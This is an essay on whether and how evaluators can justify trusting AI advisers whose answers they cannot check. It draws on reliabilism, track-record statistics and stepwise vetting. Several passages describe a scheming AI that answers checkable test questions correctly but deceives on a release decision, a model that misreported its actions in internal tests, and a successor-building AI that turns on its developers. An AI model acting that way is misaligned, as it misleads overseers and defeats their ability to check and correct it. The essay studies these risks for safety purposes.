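# Justifying trust in AI answers that the evaluator cannot check

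## What it means to trust an answer one cannot check

Trusting AI answers that nobody can check is a problem partly for AI safety research and partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. People who ask an AI system a question they could not have answered themselves may be unable to tell whether its answer is right, yet they have to decide whether to act on it. Patients are in a similar position with doctors, but they can ask another doctor, and the course of the illness eventually shows who was right. People consulting an AI system that outperforms them may have neither of these checks.

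In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe a situation that illustrates most of the difficulty. A developer must decide whether to release a new AI model. Its safety team asks a separate AI system, an adviser, whether thousands of pages of machine-learning experiments show that the model is safe. The team cannot read all those pages, and it cannot always judge what follows from the ones it does read. If the adviser answers yes, the developer could argue that the model is safe because the adviser says so. Clymer and colleagues call this a deference argument. They expect developers to turn to it last, when AI systems have become too complex for people to establish their safety more directly. They also recognize the problem that deference is most useful exactly where developers cannot evaluate the work themselves.

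The safety team here is the *evaluator*, meaning the person, group or AI model that judges whether a system's answers can be trusted. The adviser is the *system*, the AI whose answers the team is judging. The new model is only the subject of the question.

### Three situations

"Cannot check" covers several different predicaments, and the adviser's verdict involves all of them.

The team could answer some of the questions in those pages with more time. For example, enough extra readers could count how many of 40,000 test transcripts contain a refusal.

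The team could never have answered some other questions unaided, but it can check an answer once it has one, as a mathematician may verify an AI-written proof that she would not have found. For example, the adviser might report that one of the tests was worthless because its file was named "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could see the name and learn what the test was for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a mistake that an AI research agent might make and a human researcher probably would not, so reviewers may never think to look for it. Once somebody points to the file, though, anyone on the team can open it and check.

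The hard case is the question the team actually asked, which is whether the experiments, taken together, show that the model is safe. The team cannot derive the answer and would not recognise the right one if it saw it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) similarly divides tasks into three levels: those people can demonstrate, those they can only judge (such as a simulated robot's backflip), and those they cannot even judge. It compares the first two levels to P and NP, two classes of problem in complexity theory. A computer can solve problems in P quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, it can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it could have found one. The paper's example of the third level is a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do.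 Only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge the quality of the move by looking at it.

The safety question sits on the top rung because Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, would class it as a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, one that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous model by releasing it into a setting where it could do serious harm. They have to measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how informative those are. They must then combine many results whose uncertainties depend on one another. Hiring more reviewers would help if their errors were random, but it does not correct an error that they all share.

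In practice, a shortage of time may be the first problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, writing under the name roon, who says that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. If the team needs a year to settle a question, it cannot settle it in time for a release next month. More staff, sampling or a later release date would help with a backlog, but not with an answer the team could not check however much time and staff it had.

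### What a track record measures

A *checkable question* is one whose answer the evaluator can establish without relying on the system. The adviser may show the team where to look, as long as the team can then confirm the answer for itself. Checkability therefore depends on the evaluator. A question that is routine for a cryptographer may be uncheckable for a novice. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such questions in experiments, since novices can be scored against the expert's answers.

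People can also research an answer without successfully checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from an early version of GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The model is old, but the weakness was in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why a more fluent model would fix it.

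*Reliability* is the share of true answers that a source gives on a stated kind of question under stated conditions. Suppose the team tests its adviser on 500 older studies whose outcomes the team already knows, and the adviser gets 475 right, or 95%. But perhaps 400 of the questions asked whether a piece of code did what its author claimed, and the adviser got 396 of them right. The other 100 asked whether an experiment supported its conclusion, and it got 79 right. The relevant figure for the safety verdict is then closer to 79% than to 95%, if either is relevant at all. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any one answer belongs to many kinds, broad and narrow, and each kind has its own success rate.

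A *distribution shift* is a difference between the questions people test a system on and the questions they later use it for. Clymer and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A handful of testers will put less effort into finding them than millions of users will. In the adviser's case, people test it on old studies with known outcomes, then use it on a mass of new work about a model more capable than any before it.

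*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two sources make on the same questions more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. If the adviser and a second AI each err independently on 10% of questions, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, a second opinion is much less useful than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different measure, which was how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. Across 71 models and some 14,000 questions, the models agreed about 60% of the time, and the more accurate the models, the more their mistakes coincided. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a panel of ten AI judges supplied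 about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. In one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Amodei and co-authors were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, a problem that arises even when people could check every answer if they had time. By 2022, Bowman and co-authors were concerned with systems that might surpass people at most of the skills the task requires, in which case people may be unable to check the answers at all. Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such methods in production.

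### Reasons that nobody can state

Suppose the adviser backs its yes with an explanation that nobody on the team can follow. Could the team still be justified in believing the answer? *Justification* is whatever makes it reasonable to believe an answer, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes two views. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on the believer's own perspective, so two people with the same perspective are justified in believing the same things. Many of them take this perspective to mean the reasons a person can reach by reflection. Externalists hold that facts outside anyone's perspective can also affect whether a belief is justified.

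Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, a prominent externalist theory, in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that, on this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. David Armstrong had earlier compared knowledge to a good thermometer, which indicates the temperature without having reasons.

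The standard objection is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one, or that clairvoyance exists. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most internalists say that he is not justified in believing it. But the example of chicken-sexers, who sort male from female chicks accurately with no idea how they do it, has persuaded some philosophers that a person can know something without having a justified belief about it.

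A hatchery, though, has a good reason to trust its chick sorters, because the chicks grow up and somebody can count the mistakes. The safety team can't check its adviser this way, because it is trying to avoid having to wait and see how the new model turns out. An externalist can tell the team that its belief is justified *if* the adviser is in fact reliable on questions like this one, but that is little help when the team needs to find out whether it is. Regulators will not accept that conditional answer either. Clymer and colleagues want developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured rationale for thinking that a system is unlikely to do significant harm, so somebody has to be able to write the reasons down.

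The team may be able to write down an indirect reason for trusting the answer: "We cannot follow the adviser's argument, but the adviser was right on 475 of the 500 questions we could check." Many internalists could accept such a reason. Once the team offers it, much of the philosophical dispute no longer matters, and the remaining question is whether the adviser's record on those 500 questions is evidence about its answer to this one.

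### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

AI researchers and philosophers use the same word for a hoped-for solution and for a fallacy.

In AI safety, *bootstrapping* means extending trust from sources already known to be reliable to sources or questions beyond them. Clymer and colleagues describe using weaker, trusted AI systems to develop somewhat stronger ones, and repeating the process so that no single step involves an extreme distribution shift. Bowkis and colleagues describe, and then criticise, a plan of this kind in which researchers first confirm that Agent 0 is safe. Agent 0 then supplies the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 supplies the evidence about Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability.

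In epistemology, the word usually names the fault of supporting a source's reliability with evidence that already depends on trusting that source. A driver commits this fault if she concludes that her fuel gauge is accurate from its readings alone. A less confusing name for the fault is *epistemic circularity*.

The team can easily slip from one into the other. If it scores the adviser's 500 answers against outcomes that people established independently, it is extending trust outward. If it runs short of time and has a second copy of the adviser do the scoring, its situation is much closer to that of the driver and her gauge, though the spreadsheet looks the same.

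### Error and deception

An adviser that wrongly says yes may be mistaken, or it may be deceiving the team. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, separates the two with a pair of comparisons. The testers ask a model a question neutrally, to learn what it believes, and ask again with a prompt that might tempt it to mislead. Setting the second answer against the belief measures honesty, and setting the belief against the facts measures accuracy. So a model can be wrong and perfectly honest. (The method needs the neutral answer to be sincere, and a determined deceiver could falsify that one too.)

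The most serious form of deception is *scheming*, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Lesser forms are already a practical concern. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests, and that OpenAI described its behaviour as more deceptive than its predecessor's. Inaccurate disclosure does not prove a hidden objective, since a model might lose track of its own actions.

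The distinction matters because some arguments for trust cover only honest error. An adviser that makes only honest mistakes will make some of them on the team's 500 test questions, where the team can count them. A scheming adviser could work out which questions the team can check, answer those correctly, and answer falsely only on the release decision, so a perfect test score would give the team very little reason to trust its answer on that decision.

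Ruling out scheming is not enough to justify trust either. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and argue that AI-produced safety assessments could still be catastrophically wrong, partly because training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss, without any intent to deceive. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful. In one of their arguments, several advisers agree that a model is safe, and the developer reasons that they are unlikely to all be wrong together unless they are only pretending to be well-behaved. The overlap that Kim and colleagues measured counts against that premise, but it is hard to say how much, since multiple-choice questions are very different from safety assessments.

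### Five views

There are five main views on what could justify the team in believing its adviser. The most permissive is that a good enough record on checkable questions is sufficient. Supporters of *stepwise vetting* instead want each new system approved by a slightly weaker one that people already trust. Irving and colleagues hold that people can check answers they could never have found, provided a rival system points out the flaws. Others think that good answers, however many, are not enough without evidence from inside the system that what it tells people matches what it internally represents as true. Bowkis and colleagues hold that where human judgement is systematically wrong, an evaluator's approval does not indicate that an answer is correct, and so cannot justify trusting it.

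## The view that a good record on checkable questions is enough

On the most permissive of the five views, if the AI adviser has been right often enough on questions that the safety team could check, the team may also believe it on questions they cannot check. People trust many things they do not understand on the same basis. An airline passenger may not know what keeps the plane in the air, and a patient may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a prescription, but both can reasonably go ahead because planes rarely crash and the doctor has usually been right.

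The view is a form of externalism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow an illustration from Goldman, who proposed process reliabilism. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue similarly that an AI system need not understand truth to give justified outputs, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

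There is also a practical argument. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can measure a system's accuracy only once they have the right answers, and that anyone who had the right answer when deciding would not need the system. A record is therefore useful only for answers that nobody has checked yet. Everyone who tests anything draws conclusions about cases they did not test, and the dispute is over how far beyond the tested cases those conclusions may extend.

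### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the view for computers is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek worked out for computer simulations. They were responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys's worry about *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. A computer may produce and discard the steps too fast for anyone to see them, or there may be too many to check. Large simulations are opaque to everyone in this sense, so if reasonable belief required checking every step, nobody could reasonably believe a climate projection.

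Durán and Formanek reply that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation. Engineers verify a program by showing that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. The second is robustness, which researchers test by checking whether quite different models of the same thing agree. In one comparison, two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy put its peak at almost the same time, although one tracked individual people and the other tracked populations moving between regions. The second simulation produced an epidemic 5% to 10% larger. The third source is a technique's history of working or failing in earlier programs. The fourth is expert judgment about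 whether the assumptions are sensible and the results fall in the expected range, though Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also hold that a researcher who relies on a test or technique must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They admit they cannot say where the demand for reasons ends. Still, the requirement suits a safety team, which has to write its reasons down.

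Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, or "reliability indicators", into three groups. Some indicators concern technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates. Others concern the science, such as whether the developers built established concepts and expert knowledge into the algorithm. The rest are social and come from other researchers debating the output and trying to replicate it. When a team using the software BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other scientists warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, a risk the team could not have learned about from an accuracy score. The team largely accepted the warning.

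Durán denies that accuracy is enough to justify trust. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán holds that the network's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no information about. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

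A defender of track records could answer that this was just a poor record, and that Wu and Zhang should have tested the network on more varied faces, though Durán doubts it would have stayed accurate. His pneumonia example is harder to answer this way. A network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient rated people with asthma as low-risk, and statistically it was correct. But doctors assumed it was comparing patients who received the same care, when patients had received different care depending on their condition. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores could be withdrawing the care that had kept their risk low.

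So Durán, the view's most persistent defender, treats a good record as one of several reasons for trust. The bare version of the view relies on the record alone, so it depends on how much can be inferred from a record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the team draws *n* questions at random from some pool, and the adviser gets every one right. If its true error rate on that pool is *p*, and one mistake does not make another more likely, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

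(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 checks and no mistakes, the bound is about 1%. An adviser that was wrong on 1% of the pool would get through 300 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. The probability that the error rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the team thought a low error rate was before the test. Similar calculations work for records with mistakes, and the adviser's 25 errors in 500 give a bound of about 7%.

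These figures hold only for the pool from which the questions came. Suppose an AI has read 10,000 scans at a hospital, and doctors pick 300 at random, do biopsies, and find that the AI was right every time. They have learned something about the other 9,700 scans too, because any of those could have been in the sample. But if 1,000 of the scans show a condition that no biopsy can settle, the 300 must have come from the other 9,000. The doctors can then conclude that at most about 90 of those 9,000 readings are wrong, but all of the remaining 1,000 could be wrong.

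The view is therefore at its strongest for answers that people have not checked but could have. The safety verdict is different, because the team could never have drawn it as a test question. (The calculation also assumes that the adviser answers test questions in the same way as real ones, which a scheming adviser would not.)

Frequency may also be the wrong thing to measure. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies to Humphreys, who argues that egregious misrepresentations damage an algorithm's reliability in their own way, however rarely they occur. Humphreys seems to be right about release decisions. An adviser that errs once in a thousand answers is excellent if its errors cause short delays, but useless if it errs only on dangerous models. A reliabilist can allow for this by measuring the rate of serious errors separately. But to bring the bound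 down to one serious error in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 checks with no serious errors, which would take more than eight years at ten checks a day.

### Which record counts

Someone still has to decide which pool the team's question belongs to, and the generality problem makes that hard. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of a person who sees a maple tree through something solid but transparent, such as a window, and believes it is a maple. That belief fits at least three descriptions. Beliefs formed by sight are fairly reliable. Beliefs that a tree is a maple, formed on seeing maple-shaped leaves, are more reliable. Beliefs about the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction are generally unreliable. To judge whether the person is justified, a reliabilist has to say which description counts.

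The safety verdict could be judged by the adviser's overall record, which is 95%, or by its record on whether experiments support their conclusions, which is 79%. The verdict also answers an unsolved question, and nobody knows how often the adviser is right about those.

A narrower description leaves the team with less evidence, which is a problem for the obvious advice to use the narrowest one available. The 79% comes from only 100 questions, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 29%. If the team narrows the description to "verdicts on models more capable than any before them", it has no past cases and so no bound. If it narrows the description to this one answer, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer is true, which is what the team is trying to find out.

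Even precise reliability figures leave open which instances should count. Buijsman still has to ask this about machine-learning algorithms, whose reliability people know in unusual detail.

Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and parameters*, offers a general solution, which is to sort mental processes by the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs and by the psychological variables that affect how it runs. This would exclude arbitrary groupings such as "beliefs formed on a Tuesday". Its implications for language models are less clear. In one sense a model runs the same program on every question, so all its answers would share a single success rate. But it may have learned one procedure for checking code and a quite different one for weighing evidence, and nobody could tell which it had used without looking inside it.

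Other reliabilists require a process to be reliable under several descriptions, from broad to narrow. This rule is safer for the team, but it does not help justify trust in the adviser, which has no record under the narrow descriptions that matter most.

Durán accepts that some systems are reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though he notes that reports have found many of IBM's claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors, rather than Watson, could have been wrong, but hospitals in Seoul could not rely on the American record. Durán and Formanek had already warned against moving a method that has worked in one domain into a completely different one.

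Durán also thinks of reliability as a propensity. A reliable system *would* usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, and its past successes are evidence of this tendency. This account is sensible, and it explains why a lucky streak is not reliability. But someone must still specify which range is appropriate, so the generality problem remains.

### When to defer

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) builds the worry about domains into a rule for deciding when to defer. It starts from preemptionism, the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a reliably superior authority. The argument for preemptionism is based on track records. Suppose an adviser is right on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 70% of them, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the adviser will be right about 89% of the time, so if the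 person mixes her own opinion into the adviser's verdict, she will probably make it worse.

Lange thinks this goes too far, especially with AI. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but AI systems often give no such sign. A user who has put aside her own reasons then has no way to notice the mistake. He therefore proposes that people treat an AI's answer as a weighty reason to add to their own. They should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

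On this account the team should not simply defer to its adviser, because nobody has validated the adviser on the safety of unprecedented models. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities of this kind. He thinks narrow medical-imaging tools come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. The 3/*n* calculation also works best for these tools, because the patients they will be used on resemble the patients they were tested on.

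### Testing the way of reasoning

If people may defer to an AI only in domains where it has been validated, they can never defer to it on questions whose answers nobody can check. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, reports a proposal by the AI researcher Carl Shulman that might avoid this problem. Shulman would validate a way of reasoning, then use it in domains where no validation is possible.

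Developers would first train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases to intuitions about general principles. The developers would then compare the AIs on questions with verifiable answers, in areas such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the AIs that did best the unverifiable questions, including those of moral philosophy, and trust the answers. They might also combine the views of several of the best AIs, so that the peculiarities of any one constitution would matter less.

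This argument is more ambitious than the ordinary argument from a track record, and in one respect more plausible. It requires only that some habits of thought, such as taking contrary evidence seriously, help with both ethics and weather forecasting, not that the two belong to the same pool of questions.

Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy, but reports two ways it could fail. First, good reasoning in verifiable domains may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, and philosophy may need something else. Second, the right method may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, because careful reflection can make beliefs consistent and still leave them wrong.

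The objection about intuitions is serious because the test may be unable to detect faulty ones. Suppose two AIs reason identically about proofs and forecasts, and differ only in that one has the intuition that it is wrong to harm one person to save five. They will get the same scores in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so the developers will have no reason to prefer either, even though the two will give opposite answers to some moral questions.

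Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might also improve its intuitions. People often misjudge moral questions because of well-known biases, such as failing to grasp how much larger one disaster is than another, and a superintelligence presumably would not have these biases. Evolution never selected people for philosophical ability, yet they seem to know some things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. A general ability to reason may therefore work on questions unlike the tasks that produced it.

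The star example supports the plan less than it appears to, because people believe in those stars on the basis of physics they have tested extensively elsewhere, and most moral claims have no comparable body of tested theory behind them. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, but philosophers still disagree about the answer, so the example cannot show sceptics that the ability carries over. The reply about bias is better because it gives a reason to expect fewer errors from such an AI, though it cannot show that the remaining intuitions are correct. Bentham's Bulldog gives only about a 60% chance that the world could even in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

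The plan also has a fixable statistical problem. If developers test many AIs and keep the best, they will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose there are 100 AIs that each get 3% of questions wrong. On a test of 100 questions, about five of the AIs will make no mistakes, and those five are no better than the others. The developers would have to test the winners again on fresh questions before applying the 3/*n* bound. Retesting would be easy enough in mathematics, but it would not make the test any more informative about ethics. Experiments can partly investigate whether ability carries over from verifiable to unverifiable questions.

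### The layperson's problem

Even a relevant record is of little use to someone who cannot tell that it is relevant. In 2001 Goldman described a version of this problem, in which a layperson hears conflicting advice from two apparent experts and has to decide which to believe. She cannot settle the question herself, so she has to assess the experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists the five sources of evidence that Goldman thought she could use: how well each expert rebuts the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess expertise rate the two, what interests or biases they may have, and how often each has been right before.

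The safety team can use versions of all five. If two AI advisers disagree about the new model, the team can have them argue, consult other models, look up independent evaluations, ask who trained each adviser and for what purpose, and compare the two advisers' records.

Levy agrees that these are signs of a reliable expert and that people do use them, but he argues that laypeople cannot use them well enough to settle a real dispute, because doing so takes expertise they lack. For example, a well-prepared debater's rebuttals will sound convincing whether or not he is right, and will often sound better than those of a genuine expert who debates badly. Climate change disputes may persist partly because both sides appear to have good replies.

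Agreement among experts looks more promising, since anyone can find out that a consensus exists. But it adds weight only to the extent that the experts reached their opinions independently, and critics of a consensus usually dispute that independence by accusing the majority of groupthink. The layperson then has to judge whether the experts depend on one another too much, but some dependence is healthy. For example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would become less confident in a hypothesis that conflicted with it. The right amount varies between fields, and Levy argues that only someone who knows a field well can recognise it. The team would have the same trouble with a panel of AI models, whose mistakes coincide more often than chance would predict, as Kim and colleagues found.

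This criticism also applies to track records. Someone who knows no meteorology can notice whether it rained, but she would need to know some to judge whether success at predicting tomorrow's rain is a good sign in someone who predicts the climate in fifty years. Similarly, anyone on the safety team can count the adviser's 475 correct answers, but judging whether those 500 studies resemble the new one requires understanding the new one. If Levy is right, the generality problem is therefore worse in practice. Even if philosophers agreed on the right description of a question, the people who most need to rely on the system might be unable to tell which questions fit it.

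He accepts that people who already trust good sources can use such evidence to extend their trust to new ones, which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by bootstrapping. But the evidence doesn't help people who have no idea whom to trust or who started by trusting the wrong sources. The safety team is better off than most laypeople because it has expertise in machine learning and some tests that it understands. How much it can learn from the adviser's record depends on how much that expertise covers.

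### The people who use the answers

In most of these arguments, reliability is a property of the machine. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism leaves out the people who use the machine. A computer's output becomes a belief only after somebody reads it and decides what to make of it, and this step can go wrong even if the output is fine.

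Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot that helps emergency workers explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The robot's error rate is the same for both, but the more cautious person is forming beliefs reliably and the officer may not be. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that people should assess a system together with a particular group of users. Durán has since written that the relevant process includes the algorithm's social and technical setting as well as the algorithm itself, but they complain that he does not work out the consequences.

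The safety team's own success rate may therefore be lower than the adviser's 95%. If team members misread one in ten of its correct reports, only about 86% of all its reports will be both correct and correctly understood. To capture this, the test would have to measure what people believe after reading the answers. The experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which readers were overconfident, suggests that the difference between the two rates could be considerable.

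Schmidt and Blatt also complain that computational reliabilists never say how much reliability is enough. They argue that the threshold should depend on what is at stake. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable in software that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in a robot that looks for bombs. Most users could not work out the right threshold or test whether a system meets it, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that they rely mainly on certification by independent bodies that follow agreed standards.

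Someone who certifies an AI system may need to understand how it works. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists can reasonably depend on work they cannot check because the people who did it are accountable for it. On the usual view, they can also rely on an instrument if some trustworthy person understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results. This makes the comparison with air travel weaker than it first appears, since passengers do not understand the plane but its engineers do. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly questions whether anyone can establish a system's reliability while ignoring its internal features.

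Drug approval is a better comparison for the reliabilist. Regulators have approved drugs because they worked in trials, even though nobody could fully explain how. A good record seems to be enough there, or nearly enough. But a drug trial measures the outcome that matters, in patients much like those who will later take the drug. The safety team's 500 old studies are not a trial of that kind, and the team cannot safely run one on the new model.

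## The view that each system can be vetted by a slightly weaker trusted one

The adviser's record on old studies may be of little use because the new model is so different from anything in them. Supporters of stepwise vetting would have the safety team start with a much weaker adviser, whose work it could read and test for itself. Once satisfied, the team would have this adviser examine a slightly stronger one, which would then examine the next, until the chain reached an adviser able to assess the new model. The team would believe that last adviser's verdict without checking it, because a trustworthy predecessor had approved every adviser after the first.

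This argument has the form of a mathematical induction. One way to prove that something is true of every whole number from 1 upwards is to prove that it is true of 1, and that if it is true of a number *N*, it is also true of *N* + 1. In stepwise vetting, people establish that system 1 is trustworthy. The inductive step is that a trustworthy system *N* will approve system *N* + 1 only if system *N* + 1 is also trustworthy. If both parts hold, every system in the chain is trustworthy, however long the chain is.

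A trustworthy system here must be skilled at vetting other systems and able to recognise that skill in its successor. If the first adviser judged experiments honestly and well but had no idea how to examine another AI, the team could rely on its verdicts, but the chain would end there. Recognising vetting skill is hard because system 5 has to judge whether system 6 would do a good job of examining system 7, which system 5 may not understand.

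Trustworthiness also comes in degrees, unlike the properties in most mathematical proofs, which leads to a problem philosophers call the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Similarly, if each adviser is less careful than its predecessor by too little for the predecessor to notice, each approval may look reasonable, but the last adviser may still be careless.

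Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, proposed a version of this idea before today's language models existed and called it approval-directed bootstrapping. He reasoned that a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than itself, and that this agent can then help to judge the next. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues included a similar process among the ways a developer might argue that a system is safe. More recent versions have AI systems take over safety research, including building their own successors. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers handing over virtually all of this work, along with strategic decisions and the management of outside threats.

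### A researcher with three months to work

Suppose developers have an AI that can faithfully simulate a skilled safety researcher for three months, producing the work she would have produced in that time. They would prefer a simulation that could work for decades, but they could not check decades of its work. They therefore use the three-month simulation to create and check one that can work for six months. The six-month simulation does the same for a twelve-month one, and so on. After ten doublings, the simulation can work for 3 × 2^10 months, or 256 years.

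A simulation might create something more capable than itself by running many copies of itself. Together, the copies would try to produce what one researcher would produce in six months, and developers could use the results to train the next simulation. Copies could also check the new simulation. Ten copies with three months each have 30 months of working time in total, and supporters think this is enough to tell whether the new simulation is as competent as the researcher would be with six months.

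The weaker simulations can supervise the stronger one closely while it does short tasks, but they then have to let it build its own successor, which they cannot supervise as closely. By the end, people are relying on systems they could not stop. Critics have compared the plan to a line of people in which each supervises someone slightly cleverer, with the dullest supposedly in charge of the genius at the far end. Supporters reply that each system only has to create a successor that deserves trust, so nobody at the bottom has to control the top.

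Proponents want the steps to be small because good behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks. If the six-month simulation is honest and careful in every test and then behaves terribly on a slightly longer task, something must explain the change. An outsider might have jailbroken it, or somebody might have tampered with its training data. If developers can rule out both, the most likely remaining explanation is that the simulation was scheming and waiting for its chance. It might do all its six-month tasks properly and turn on its developers only when they asked it to build a successor. Developers therefore mainly have to find out whether a slightly more capable system is pretending, rather than predict how a vastly more capable one will behave. This may still be very hard, and it probably requires evidence from inside the system.

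But a system can also fail on a new task without ever having pretended. If a kind, well-behaved musician were put in charge of a country's economy and ruined it, that wouldn't show that her kindness was an act, because running an economy takes skills that her previous life never tested. The same could happen in the chain, because a small increase in working time may bring a new kind of work. A simulated researcher with three months might carry out a project that somebody else chose, whereas one with two years might have to decide which projects are worth doing, and it could judge that badly even if it were honest.

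### Recognising better work

Philosophy is hard to vet step by step because nobody has an answer key. Philosophers could still start a chain by grading AIs for competence instead of agreement, as they already do with students. A supervisor may give a top mark to a dissertation that defends a view she rejects, because its author found a premise everyone else had overlooked or answered the best objection fairly. A panel of philosophers would grade many AIs this way and choose the best. That AI, which might be a slightly better philosopher than anyone on the panel, would grade the next group, and so on. Since the grades don't depend on the conclusions, the panel's opinions need not limit what later AIs conclude.

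The plan assumes that people can recognise better work than they can produce. To some extent they clearly can. A philosophy student may see at once that an objection defeats her argument, even though she would not have thought of it herself. But she sees this only because she can follow the objection. If it depended on a distinction she could not grasp, she might not be able to tell whether it was profound or merely obscure.

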